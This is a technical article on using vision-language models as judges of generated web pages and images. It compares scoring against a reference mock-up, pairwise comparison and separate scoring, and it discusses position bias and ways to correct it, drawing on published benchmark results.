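A reference image removes the problem of candidate order only if each call contains a single candidate, because two candidates still have to be shown in some order. A reference also changes what the judge measures, since a page can closely match its mock-up without being good.

### Three arrangements

Suppose a designer has drawn a mock-up of the salon's booking page and two models have each built a page. A developer can use a third image in these ways:

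| Arrangement | Images | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate with a target | Mock-up, page A | How similar is the page to the mock-up? | A score, such as 0 to 100 |
| Two candidates with a target | Mock-up, page A, page B | Which page is closer to the mock-up? | A or B, often with a score for each |
| One candidate with a fixed baseline | Baseline page, page A | Which page better meets the request? | A win, loss or tie for page A |

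A baseline is another attempt at the same job, such as a salon's current page or the output of an older model. Unlike a target, a baseline can be beaten. Comparing each candidate with the baseline takes one call, but if two candidates both win, the verdicts don't show which is better. To rank models, a developer has to count how often each one beats the baseline over many requests.

### Scoring one page against its target

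In *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), the GLM-V Team tested how well these two open models could rebuild web pages from screenshots. The team used OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge and told it in the prompt that the first image was the reference and the second was a rendering of generated code. The judge had to give a brief explanation and a similarity score, where "0 means completely different and 100 means identical".

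The team counts a page as faithful if it scores at least 80 and reports the share of pages that pass. Small differences in fonts and resolution keep almost every page below 100, but the team found in a manual check that pages scoring 80 or more generally looked consistent with their references. On Design2Code, a benchmark of 484 real web pages, GLM-4.5V passed on 82.2% with reasoning on and 84.5% with it off.

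The threshold discards most of the information in the score. Pages with scores of 81 and 99 count the same, and so do pages with scores of 79 and 10. A model could improve many of its weakest pages without changing the result.

### From separate scores to a comparison

In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to build a page from a screenshot and then improve it over several rounds, which they call polishing. In each round, the model receives the target screenshot, its current code and a screenshot of the page that code produces. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried several versions and learned from the reward that a judge, GLM-4.5V, gave each one.

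When the model builds a page from scratch, the reward is the judge's similarity score divided by 100. The prompt again puts the reference first, but it also lists what to compare: layout, colours, typography, spacing, and details such as icons and borders.

Polishing needs a different reward, because a new version should be closer to the target than the previous one. The researchers' first design scores both versions against the target in separate calls. A new version gets a reward of −1 if it fails to render, 0 if it scores no higher than the previous version, and its own score otherwise. However, a judge may be stricter in one call than in the next. If the previous salon page scores 82 and a slightly better version scores 81, the better version gets a reward of 0.

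The second design, called the comparator, puts the target, the previous version and the new version in one prompt. The judge scores both versions, weighting layout at 30%, colour at 25%, typography at 20%, spacing at 15% and details at 10%. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the content of photographs and icons. The judge then states whether the second or third image is closer to the target.

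A simple model shows what this gains and what it risks. Let q be how close each version really is to the target, c how generous the judge is in a given call, and p any bonus that comes from an image's place in the prompt. Leaving out other random error, the score differences are:

Separate calls: new − previous = (q_new − q_previous) + (c₂ − c₁)

One shared call: new − previous = (q_new − q_previous) + (p₃ − p₂)

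Scoring both versions in the same call removes differences in strictness between calls, but the order of the versions can now affect the result. If the judge adds three points to whichever version comes last, a new version shown last will still pass even if it is up to three points worse than the previous one.

The third design ranks the new versions against one another. Yang, Hong and colleagues generate about 16 per round. The comparator first checks each one against the same previous version. Those that pass start with a reward of 1, and the comparator then compares every pair of them, using the target as the reference. Each win adds 1 to a version's reward, and a tie adds half a point to both. If all 16 pass, this takes 16 + 120 = 136 calls.

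Position bias would affect the two stages differently. In the first, the previous version is always the second image and the new version the third, so any preference for the last image helps every new version equally. For the second stage, the first version of the paper lists only one call to the judge per pair. If a program showed each pair in numerical order, version 16 would come last in all 15 of its comparisons and version 1 in none.

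#### What each reward achieved

The researchers tested the three designs on 100 synthetic and 100 real pages. A polish counted as a success if another judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the polished page closer to the target than the initial page.

| Training | Synthetic pages | Real pages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 89% | 76% | 82.5% |
| Separate scores | 91% | 75% | 83.0% |
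| Comparator | 93% | 78% | 85.5% |
| Comparator, all pairs | 93% | 79% | 86.0% |

(The 93% in the last row follows from the other two figures.)

The comparator succeeds on five more of the 200 pages than separate scoring does, and comparing all pairs adds one more page. With 200 pages, a success rate of about 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The results favour the comparator, but they are weak evidence that the many extra comparisons help.

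Yang, Hong and colleagues found standard vision-language models unreliable at comparing several images, so they fine-tuned GLM-4.5V to serve as the comparator. Without fine-tuning, the comparator lowered the polishing model's performance by 3%. A developer who puts three images in a prompt for a judge that hasn't been fine-tuned for comparison may therefore do worse than one who scores each page separately.

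For building pages from scratch, the judge's similarity score gave better results than CLIP similarity, which compares the features that an image encoder extracts from each page. On Flame-React-Eval, a set of 80 designs to rebuild in React, the judge's scores raised accuracy from 85.0% to 89.0%, while CLIP lowered it to 72.2%. On Design2Code, the judge's scores raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.6%, and CLIP lowered it to 62.0%. However, the paper's main results list the starting model at 79.3% on Design2Code rather than 72.3%, so the small gain there is uncertain. The final evaluation also used a vision-language judge, which may favour a model trained with a similar judge.

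### How often these judges agree with people

In a revised version of the paper, Yang, Hong and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with people's. On 100 Design2Code pages, o4-mini agreed with human judgments 92% of the time when it compared one page with its target. On the polishing task, which required choosing which of two versions was closer to the target, it agreed 77% of the time. GPT-5 reached 85% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%, so the researchers chose Gemini for that task.

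The extra image may explain only part of o4-mini's drop, because two versions of one page often differ only slightly, which makes the choice harder in any format. Scoring the same versions separately against the target and comparing the scores would show how much of the drop comes from the three-image prompt.

Agreement on individual scores was moderate. Three people rated 80 difficult pages from 0 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.65 with the judge's scores. The researchers counted a page as good if its human rating was 4 or more. The judge agreed with this classification on 82.3% of pages and passed 98% of the good ones, but about 18% of the pages it passed were not good. These figures imply that people rated about three-quarters of the pages as good, so a judge that passed every page would agree about 75% of the time.

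The choice of judge also changes the scores. Four judges ranked the same four models in the same order, but GPT-5's score ranged from 82.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge to 93.2 with GLM-4.5V, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ranged from 33.1 to 56.6. Scores from different judges are not comparable, even when the prompt and the pages are the same.

Across five repeats of the whole evaluation, the standard deviations were between 0.36 and 1.31 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Neither check tests for position bias.

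Random variation matters more when two versions are close. In the revised paper, polishing raised the score in 74.5% of cases where the page started below 80, but in only 53.1% where it started at 80 or above. Random variation alone would raise the score about half the time. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the model nearing its limit, which is consistent with polishing having little or no effect on the higher-scoring pages.

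### What the reference added in VisionQ

*UI2Code^N* always shows the target, so its results cannot show whether judges need it. *VisionQ*, in which judges choose among lettered crops from research figures, tests this more directly. Its standard prompt omits the reference and truncates 126 of the 309 questions. The researchers restored the full questions and removed method names. They then added a reference, such as the input photograph or the correct result, in a row above the options for the 205 questions that had one.

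The table shows the change in accuracy from the standard prompt, in percentage points.

| Judge | Full question | Full question and reference | 95% interval with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | −0.3 | −8.8 | −16.2 to −1.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −1.0 | +9.3 | above zero |
| Gemma-4-31B | +2.6 | +8.3 | above zero |
| MiMo v2.5 | +1.6 | +5.9 | includes zero |
| GPT-5.3-codex | +0.6 | +9.8 | +3.1 to +16.4 |
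| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.9 | +4.9 | +0.4 to +9.8 |

The full question alone made no clear difference, since all six intervals include zero. When the judges also had the reference, accuracy rose for the five larger ones, clearly for four of them, and fell for the smallest.

The researchers credit the reference for these gains. That is the most likely explanation, but they did not test the reference with the shortened questions, so the full wording might help only when the judge can also see the reference. In addition, the full-question results cover all 309 questions, while the combined results cover only 205.

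The evidence is weaker on a subset that excludes questions with faulty options, such as a correct result shown among the candidates. The changes are in the same direction for all six judges, but the subset has just 175 questions, so only the gains for Gemma-4-31B (+10.9 points) and GPT-5.3-codex (+9.1) are clearly above zero.

The extra row also reduces detail, because the whole composite has to fit within a 1,024-pixel limit. Four square crops with their banners make a composite 1,152 pixels high, so the crops shrink from 512 to about 455 pixels. A reference row raises the height to 1,728 pixels and shrinks the crops to about 303. The larger judges improved despite this loss of detail. The loss might have contributed to the drop for Gemma-4-E4B, although the researchers did not test that.

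Two human raters also agreed with the answer key more often when they saw the reference. On 79 questions, one rater's agreement rose from 58.2% to 64.6% and the other's from 43.0% to 55.7%. They always answered without the reference first, so seeing the options a second time may account for part of the gain.

*VisionQ* illustrates the effect with a question about 3D reconstruction. Two of the six judges chose the keyed answer with the standard prompt, and two did with the full question but no reference. All six chose it when given the full question and the reference. This single example is not typical of Gemma-4-E4B, which answered correctly here but did worse with references overall.

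### Which order effects remain

When each call shows only one candidate, the prompt can always put the mock-up first and the candidate's page second, so position gives no candidate an advantage over another. But the scores might change if the order were reversed.

If putting the mock-up first adds four points to every score, the salon pages keep the same ranking, but a page that would otherwise score 78 would reach 82 and could pass a threshold it would have missed. A shift that varies from page to page could also change the ranking.

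The GLM-V Team and Yang, Hong and colleagues both put the reference first in their prompts. Published tests of the opposite order on interfaces are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of images. *PairBench* (2025), a benchmark of how models compare pairs of images, found that most models do not give exactly the same similarity score when the two images are swapped. It therefore introduced a measure of symmetry that tolerates small differences.

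*MM-OPERA* (2025) tests how well models explain associations between two images. When the image order was reversed, GPT-4o's answers received the same score in 69.25% of 400 cases, compared with only 40.25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to do better with the original order, and the researchers suggest it may treat the first image as context and the second as the target. That would be a role-order effect, but the scores measure the quality of an explanation, not the similarity of two designs.

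A developer can test for this effect by showing the same mock-up and page in both orders and stating each image's role correctly each time (for example, "The first image is the generated page and the second is the mock-up"). The scores should match, apart from the variation seen when each prompt is repeated unchanged. Swapping the images without changing the description is a different test, because the judge then has to treat the mock-up as a copy of the page. A missing button becomes an added one, and the judge may reasonably score the two differently.

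With two candidates, the developer must also check whether their order affects the judgment. When both come after the reference, as in *AmbiHTMLBench*, one page is always closer to the reference in the prompt and the other closer to the end. *VLIC* (2025), a study of image compression, uses the same layout with an original and two compressed versions, and the judge rates which version is closer to the original on a scale from −5 to 5. *VLIC* runs each comparison twice, with the two versions swapped, rather than relying on the original to prevent position bias.

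Candidate order can have a large effect on verdicts. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) audits judges that compare edited images. Swapping the display order reversed 60.9% of the verdicts of one judge, qwen3.5, while repeating the same prompt reversed only 10.5%. The other judges also reversed more often after a swap than on a repeat, but the gap was smaller. A developer can measure the same effect with mock-ups by keeping the mock-up first and swapping only the candidates.

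The example answer in a prompt may also bias the judge. In the prompt that Yang, Hong and colleagues use to evaluate polishing, the example gives the second image 85 points and the third 78, then names the second as better. If a judge imitates this example, the initial page, shown second, would gain an advantage over the polished page, shown third. Nobody has measured whether that happens, but a developer can avoid the risk by leaving the winner blank in the example.

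### When similarity is the wrong measure

A similarity score cannot reward a page for improving on its target. Suppose the mock-up for a salon's website shows prices in pale grey on white. A model that copies them exactly can score 100, while one that darkens them so customers can read them loses points for colour. That penalty is correct if the task is to reproduce the mock-up, but the score should not count as a measure of design quality.

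Judges sometimes rate a copy above its original. *DiffSpot* (2026) had three judges view screenshots of web pages one at a time and rate how real each looked from 1 to 5. In every group, versions rendered from code scored 0.04 to 0.40 points higher on average than the original pages. Looking real is not the same as being well designed, but a similarity score could not have placed a copy above its original, because an original matches itself perfectly.

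A prompt can allow some differences from the target, as the *UI2Code^N* comparator's does for photographs and icons. This works when the developer knows in advance which changes are acceptable, but it does not help the judge recognise an unexpected improvement.

Many requests have no target design. For example, many different apps could satisfy each written request in Yang and colleagues' *BoT-GRPO*. A developer could first ask a strong model to design a reference, but the scores would then favour pages that happen to resemble that design.

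A fixed baseline avoids this problem, since the judge can prefer a page that looks nothing like it. But the two pages still have to be shown in some order. Suppose a developer always put the baseline first and the judge had the same position bias that Bougie and colleagues found in GPT-5 on real interfaces. Candidates better than the baseline would win 89.8% of the time, but worse ones would still win 66.1%. The ranking of the candidates might still be right, because all of them would get the same advantage, but winning more than half of the comparisons would not show that a candidate was better than the baseline.

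## Scoring each page on its own

When a judge scores each page in its own call, the order of the pages cannot affect the verdict. But on pairs of generated web pages, general-purpose models agree with experts less often when scoring pages separately than when shown both together. Yes-or-no checklists reduce this difference, and two small models have probably done better with separate scores.

### From two scores to a preference

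The developer sends the same instructions with one page at a time and compares the two scores, s(X) and s(Y):

X wins if s(X) − s(Y) > t

Y wins if s(Y) − s(X) > t

Otherwise the pair is a tie

Here t is the score lead a page needs to win. If t is 0, only equal scores tie. A higher t stops tiny differences from deciding the verdict but produces more ties.

Scoring each page on its own requires independent calls. If a developer requests both scores in one conversation, the judge scores the second page with the first page and its score still in view, so order can matter again. The same applies if the developer requests both scores in a single prompt. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) reproduces a prompt of this kind from *MJ-Bench*, in which the judge rates two generated images from 1 to 10, names the better one and tries to avoid a tie.

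### Two pages that both score 6

Suppose a judge rates the two salon pages from 1 to 7. Page X lists a price beside each service, while page Y puts the prices in a separate block. The judge might give X 6.3 and Y 5.8 if it could answer in decimals, but it has to use whole numbers, so both pages get a 6 and tie. When the same judge sees the pages together, it picks X whichever page comes first, because the prices are easier to find. A direct comparison can pick up a half-point difference because the judge only has to decide which page is better.

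Ties become more common when scores bunch together. If the judge gives score k to a share pₖ of all pages, two pages picked at random tie with this probability:

Chance of a tie = Σ pₖ²

A judge that used all seven scores equally often would tie on 14% of pairs. One that gave 20% of pages a 5, 60% a 6 and 20% a 7 would tie on 44% (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.04).

Real judges do bunch their scores. In *MLLM as a UI Judge*, Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to rate screens from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. Even with each score taken as the median of ten runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave every screen in the "browsing and discovery" category a 7 for ease of use, so those scores could not rank the screens.

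A judge can also be stricter in one call than in the next, as it can when scoring similarity to a mock-up. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and X is truly half a point better than Y. Ignoring rounding, Y would still get the higher score 24% of the time. Averaging four scores per page would reduce this to 8%. Scoring ten candidates this way takes 40 calls, compared with 90 for judging every pair in both orders.

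Averaging does not help if the judge makes the same mistake every time, such as marking down all dark pages. It also does not make scores from different judges comparable, so a developer who switches judges has to score the old pages again.

#### Finer scores without more calls

A developer can avoid most ties by reading the probabilities that the model gives to different answers, if the provider makes them available. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Read-out*, use two such methods on photographs. One subtracts the model's raw score for the word "poor" from its raw score for "good". The other uses five words, from "excellent" to "bad", and averages their values:

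Score = 1 × P(excellent) + 0.75 × P(good) + 0.5 × P(fair) + 0.25 × P(poor) + 0 × P(bad)

If page X gets 30% for "excellent", 60% for "good" and 10% for "fair", its score is 0.80. If page Y gets 20%, 60% and 20%, its score is 0.75. The judge's most likely answer is "good" for both pages, but the probabilities separate them. Using the probabilities avoids rounding each page to a single label, though the finer score can still be wrong.

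### Web pages built by two models

*WebDevJudge* compares the two methods on 654 pairs of pages. In the main test, the judge graded each page from 1 to 5 on the same 13 criteria with both methods, so the main difference was whether it could see the other page.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 70.34% of pairs when it was given both pages together and on 60.86% when it scored them separately. All 17 models agreed with the experts more often when given both pages. The gain ranged from 5.1 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Li and colleagues describe the average gain as over 8 points, and the gains in their published results average 10.4. Agreement was higher for pairwise judging even though each judge received each pair in only one order, so the pairwise results include any errors from position bias.

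The experts called 109 of the pairs ties. Separate scoring recognised more of these, but it did much worse on the rest. The published percentages give these counts for GPT-4.1:

| Expert label | Pairs | Correct with separate scores | Correct with both pages in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page is better | 545 | 380 | 455 |
| Tie | 109 | 18 | 5 |

Neither method recognised ties well. Separate scoring made 165 errors on pairs with a winner, and some of these may be false ties, where the two totals were equal or too close to decide between the pages.

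The models also agreed with each other more when they compared pages directly. Two models usually gave the same verdict on more than 75% of pairs, but on only 50–65% when they scored pages separately. Li and colleagues conclude that models differ more in their absolute standards than in their relative preferences. The results fit this explanation, but false ties would also lower agreement.

#### The advantage is smaller with screenshots alone

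The researchers also varied the input for five of the models, with these average agreement rates:

| Input | Separate scores | Both pages in view | Advantage of seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 53.7% | 60.3% | 6.6 points |
| Code only | 56.4% | 66.8% | 10.4 points |
| Code and screenshot | 55.6% | 68.1% | 12.5 points |

Naming the page stored second every time would match the experts on 42.2% of pairs, so every figure is above that baseline.

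Adding the code to the screenshot raised agreement by almost 8 points when the judge was given both pages together, but by only 2 points when it scored them separately. A feature missing from one page may be easier to notice when the other page's code contains it, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

A developer whose judge is given only screenshots can therefore expect about half the advantage that the main results suggest. All five models still did better when shown both pages together, but the gain for Claude Sonnet 4 was only 3.8 points, or 25 of the 654 pairs.

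#### Yes-or-no checks

Separate scoring improved when rubrics replaced the 1-to-5 grades. The rubrics had about 30 checks on average, such as whether a page has a field for entering a rating. For a single page, the judge marks each check as passed or failed, and the score is a weighted sum of the pass rates. When shown both pages, the judge decides which does better on each check.

Eight models used both kinds of guidance. On the 545 pairs with a winner, their average agreement rates were:

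| Guidance | Separate scores | Both pages in view | Advantage of seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 grades from 1 to 5 | 64.4% | 79.0% | 14.7 points |
| Yes-or-no rubric | 74.1% | 79.4% | 5.3 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

Rubrics removed almost two-thirds of the gap. They helped Qwen2.5-VL-72B most, raising its agreement with separate scores from 53.4% to 73.4%. When judges saw both pages together, rubrics made little difference on average.

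A judge may find it easier to decide whether a button is present than whether a layout deserves a 4 or a 5. But the experts had used the same rubrics to label the pairs, so the judge also had the experts' criteria. The gain would probably be smaller with a checklist the experts had never seen. Grading each item in the same rubric from 1 to 5 would show how much of the gain comes from the yes-or-no format.

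### Ratings that are close but rank badly

*WebDevJudge* measures whether the better page gets the higher score, while Luera and colleagues also measure how close the scores are to people's ratings. Crowd workers rated each screen on its own from 1 to 7. After exclusions, the researchers had 9,296 completed questionnaires on 24 professionally designed screens, including landing pages, receipts and catalogues.

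Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were within one point of the human ratings 77% of the time, compared with 74% for Llama 3.2 11B and 72% for GPT-4o. A program that gave every screen a 6 would do better. The human ratings averaged 6.10 with a standard deviation of 1.06, so at most about 20% of them can be 4 or lower. The program would therefore be within one point of at least about 80% of individual ratings, and it would do better still against each screen's average.

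Small errors also don't guarantee a good ranking. On comfort, the models' scores differed from the average human rating by only 0.24 to 0.29 points, but they hardly predicted which screens people found more comfortable. On how interesting a screen was, the errors were much larger, from 0.62 to 1.19 points, because all three models scored too low, yet this was the quality on which their rankings were closest to people's. This is possible because a judge that scores every page too low by the same amount can still rank them correctly.

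#### Direct comparison on the same screens

The researchers then showed the models two screens at a time and asked which one an ordinary person would prefer on each quality. Average accuracy was 60.0% for Claude, 59.6% for GPT-4o and 53.0% for Llama. When people had rated the two screens almost equally, all three models scored slightly above 50%. When the average human ratings differed most, accuracy reached about 93% for Claude and 90% for GPT-4o, but only about 60% for Llama.

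The researchers counted the screen with the higher average rating as the preferred one, although nobody had asked people to choose between two screens. With about 387 questionnaires per screen, two averages that differ by less than about 0.15 points could easily reverse order in a new sample, so some of the hardest pairs may have no reliable answer.

Position bias could also have lowered the models' accuracy, since the prompt shows "UI-A" and then "UI-B" and the paper reports no test with the screens swapped.

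The separate scores allow a rough comparison between the two methods. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is:

Agreement = (1 + tau) / 2

Averaging tau over the nine qualities gives these estimates:

| Model | Separate scores, estimated | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
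| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 62% | 53% |

The results suggest that Claude and GPT-4o gained little from comparing screens directly, while Llama did better with separate scores. A small model may be able to rate one screen but confuse two shown together. Tied scores make the estimates inexact, and the separate scores had the benefit of ten runs per screen.

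### Evidence from photographs

People tend to find comparing two images easier than judging one. *Q-Bench+* (2024) tested people and models on questions about visual properties such as lighting and sharpness. People without professional experience did about 6% better on questions about two images than on questions about one. A non-expert may not know whether a dim photograph is too dark, but can tell which of two is darker. The open models in the same benchmark were still weak at comparing pairs.

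Li, Cai and colleagues found that models' internal states predict a photograph's quality better than their answers do. They fitted a linear formula to the internal state of each of five models just before it answered. On KonIQ, a collection of photographs with human quality ratings, the formula's scores had rank correlations with the ratings of 0.84 to 0.91, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 for the models' own choices between "good" and "poor". The models gave more weight to colour and less to sharpness than people did.

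The researchers then changed a single neuron in the last layer so that the answer made better use of this information. They fitted the change to 2,000 rated photographs, using prompts that showed one image at a time. To test whether the change also helped with comparisons, they chose 500 pairs whose human ratings differed by at least 10 points out of 100. In the two-image test, they showed each model every pair in both orders and combined its answers to cancel position bias.

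| Model | Two images, original model | Two images, edited model | Separate scores, edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 71.5% | 71.7–73.0% | 93.8–94.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.6% | 87.7–88.0% | 95.4–95.6% |

The ranges cover five versions of the edit. After the edit, the smaller model was right on about 94% of pairs when it scored the photographs separately, but on no more than 73% when it saw them together. The model had the information needed for the right verdict, but the comparison question did not elicit it. The original 0.8B model named the first image on only 20% of pairs when asked once, but position bias can't fully explain the gap because the accuracy figures already combine both orders.

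This comparison favors separate scoring, because the edit trained the model only for that format. The original models' rank correlations over the whole test set, 0.64 for the 0.8B model and 0.74 for the 4B model, give a rough idea of how well separate scoring works without the edit. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, separate scores would order about 73% and 77% of all pairs correctly.

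Accuracy should be higher on the 500 selected pairs, since their ratings differ clearly. For the edited 0.8B model, the same calculation gives 80% on all pairs, and the model reached 94% on the selected ones. The original 0.8B model would therefore probably beat its 71.5% by scoring each photograph separately. For the 4B model, the estimate is too rough to show which format is better.

Blur and exposure are also simpler to judge than a booking page, where the judge has to consider the user's request and whether the important features are present. These results show that direct comparison is not always better, but they don't show how often separate scoring would be better for interfaces.

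### Training a judge to give separate scores

A developer can also use comparisons to train a judge that scores each image alone. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this for generated and edited images in *Think Before You Score*. Their 9-billion-parameter model writes a list of checks for the image, answers each with yes or no, summarises the results and then gives a score. They trained it first on about 48,000 examples with scores and explanations, then on about 4,000 pairs with a known preference.

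They added the pairs because two images can both follow the instructions and receive similar high scores even though one looks more realistic. A common way to learn from pairs rewards the model according to the gap between the two scores:

Reward = σ((s₊ − s₋ − m) / τ)

Here s₊ is the score of the preferred image, s₋ is the score of the other, m is a margin, and τ controls how quickly the reward rises. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A wider gap always earns a higher reward, so training pushed the scores towards the two ends of the scale. That reduces ties but makes a slightly better image look far better.

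Bai and colleagues replaced this with a fixed reward. The model scores each image eight times, and each score gets a reward of 1 if it is on the correct side of the other image's average score by more than the margin m. A wider gap doesn't increase the reward, so the model can learn the right order without exaggerating the difference.

With separate scoring, the untrained model was right on 58.9% and 59.4% of pairs in two benchmarks of generated images. Training on the scored examples raised this to 70.1% and 65.8%, and training on the pairs then raised it to 71.2% and 67.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the scored examples, which taught the model to write checks and scores. Gemini 3 Pro was still more accurate, at 73.1% and 74.4%.

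These accuracies for separate scoring leave out tied pairs. A judge that tied on 20% of pairs and was right on 70% of the others would have a reported accuracy of 70%, but it would name the correct winner on only 56% of all pairs. A developer should check how often the judge ties before relying on such a figure.

### Preferences that depend on the pair

Training cannot remove every limit of separate scoring. *TASTE* argues that independent scores cannot express preferences that depend on which two designs someone is comparing. If page X scores higher than Y, and Y scores higher than Z, then X must also score higher than Z, but human preferences don't always follow this rule.

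Suppose three designers rank three salon pages, X, Y and Z. The first prefers X, then Y, then Z. The second prefers Y, then Z, then X, and the third prefers Z, then X, then Y. Each designer is consistent, but two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of scores can match all three majority verdicts. A pairwise judge can, but its verdicts then form a cycle with no best page, and a developer who needs a ranking must find some way to break the cycle.

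Seeing the other page can also change what a judge checks for. A judge that sees only page Y may not check for cancellation rules. If it also sees page X, which displays them next to the booking button, their absence from Y becomes obvious. When the pages are scored separately, the judge can account for the missing rules only if its instructions mention them.

### When each method has done better

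For whole web pages, the evidence favours having a large general-purpose model compare two pages directly, especially if it can read the source code. The advantage is smaller with screenshots alone, and the researchers did not test whether it holds when two pages differ only slightly. Position bias is much stronger on such pairs, so scoring each page separately might work relatively better there, unless most of the scores tie.

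Separate scoring is a better choice when a small model has trouble with two images, when the judge was trained to score one image at a time, or when a developer can write the requirements as specific checks. Only separate scoring shows whether a page meets a fixed standard, because a judge comparing two salon pages directly can pick a winner even when both are unusable.

A developer with many candidates can score each page once, then compare only the best ones in pairs. With ten pages, scoring takes 10 calls, and comparing the best four in both orders takes another 12 (6 pairs × 2 orders). The total is 22 calls, instead of the 90 needed to compare every pair of the ten pages in both orders. The first round should remove only pages that are clearly behind, because a single score can easily be half a point too low.

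## Correcting for order, and the cost of leaving it uncorrected

The simplest correction for order is to ask about each pair twice, swapping the designs the second time, and combine the answers. This doubles the number of calls, and the result still depends on how the developer handles pairs where the two answers disagree. Other remedies adjust the judge's probabilities, make it argue for both designs, or change the model.

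### Three ways to combine two answers

Suppose tools X and Y each build a page for ten requests, and a judge compares each pair of pages in both orders. The developer can also see the probability the judge gives to each answer.

| Pairs | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Probability of X, averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | X | X | above 50% |
| 5–6 | X | Y | 60% |
| 7–9 | X | Y | 40% |
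| 10 | Y | Y | below 50% |

The judge reverses its verdict on five pairs, each time picking whichever page comes first. The developer can average the two answers, call a disagreement a tie, or discard the pair. X's win rate depends on the choice:

| Rule | Calculation | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once, with X first | 9 / 10 | 90% |
| Ask once, with Y first | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Average the two verdicts | (4 + 5 × ½) / 10 | 65% |
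| Average the two probabilities, then pick a winner | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Call a disagreement a tie worth half a point | (4 + 5 × ½) / 10 | 65% |
| Call a disagreement a tie worth nothing | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Discard the pair | 4 / 5 | 80% |

Averaging the verdicts gives the same win rate as counting each disagreement as a tie worth half a point. If ties are worth nothing, X wins 40% and Y 10%, so the developer should also report the 50% tie rate.

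Discarding inconsistent pairs gives X its highest win rate under any both-order rule, because X won four of the five pairs on which the judge was consistent. This rule treats the consistent pairs as typical, but the discarded ones are probably closer, and X might win only about half of them. Discarding can also leave little data. GPT-5 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 38% of the 300 A/B-tested interface pairs, so about 114 would remain. The rule makes more sense for building a training set, where a wrong label may do more harm than a missing one.

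### What a random order can and cannot do

Asking about each pair once, in a random order, takes fewer queries. X's expected win rate in the example is still 65%, the same as with averaged verdicts, because X has an even chance of winning each of the five unstable pairs. With only ten pairs, X's measured win rate could range from 40% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points.

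Random order is good enough for ranking tools over many requests. Position bias still pulls every win rate towards 50%, which makes similar tools harder to tell apart, but it doesn't favour any of them. The order must be random for each pair, because a script that always puts the tools in alphabetical order gives one of them the favoured position every time.

Randomising the order does not make any single verdict more reliable. GPT-5's accuracy on the interface pairs was 56 points higher when the winner came second. In random order it would be right 61.9% of the time, but 78% of its verdicts would favour the second page. Only 58% of those would be right, compared with 77% of its verdicts for the first page. A developer who needs to know which of two particular salon pages is better could not rely on one call.

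With a fixed number of calls, a developer can judge many pairs once or half as many in both orders. Liusie and colleagues compared these options for FlanT5-3B, a small language model, when it ranked summaries by coherence. Judging more pairs once improved the rank correlation with human scores by only about one point out of 100. This model had a mild position bias, picking the first summary 37–43% of the time, so judging both orders might help more with a more biased judge.

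### Adding up the judge's confidence

A pair with two conflicting verdicts can still have a likely winner, because the judge may be much more confident in one order than in the other. Log-odds make this easy to calculate. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and positive above it. Let d be how strongly the judge prefers X for its content, and b the bonus for coming first:

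Log-odds for X when X comes first = d + b

Log-odds for X when Y comes first = d − b

Sum = 2d

If d is 0.5 and b is 1.2, the judge gives X a probability of 85% when X comes first and 33% when Y does. It picks the first page both times, so the verdicts alone suggest a tie. The sum of the log-odds is 1.0, which favours X. With two orders, this sum always gives the same winner as the average of the two probabilities. The bonus b cancels completely only if it is the same size in both orders.

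*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* tests this with five open models as judges, using 729 pairs of generated images from *MJ-Bench*. The table shows how often each judge picked the image that people preferred.

| Judge | Preferred image first | Preferred image second | One call, random order | Both orders, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.6% | 45.1% | 65.8% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.6% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
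| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.4% | 43.3% | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 83.2% | 49.7% | 66.4% | 69.4% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 68.4% | 61.0% | 64.7% | 64.5% |

Summing clearly helped the first four judges, and it helped most where the gap between the two orders was widest. UnifiedReward had the smallest gap and gained nothing.

This method needs the probabilities behind the judge's answer, which some providers do not return. Liusie and colleagues suggest estimating them by asking the same question several times and counting the answers, but each repeat requires another call.

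### Reweighting a judge that leans

Liusie and colleagues also correct position bias with a single adjustment to all of the judge's probabilities. If p is the probability that the first candidate is better, the adjusted probability is:

p' = αp / (αp + 1 − p)

A value of α below 1 makes the first position less likely to win, and a value above 1 makes it more likely. The developer chooses α so that each position wins half the comparisons in a set. This requires no human labels, but the set must contain every pair in both orders, or enough pairs in random order.

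Suppose a judge leans so strongly towards the first page that half of its values of p are above 0.8. To even out the positions, a probability of 0.8 has to become 0.5, so α = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the judge gives the first salon page a probability of 0.7, the adjusted value is:

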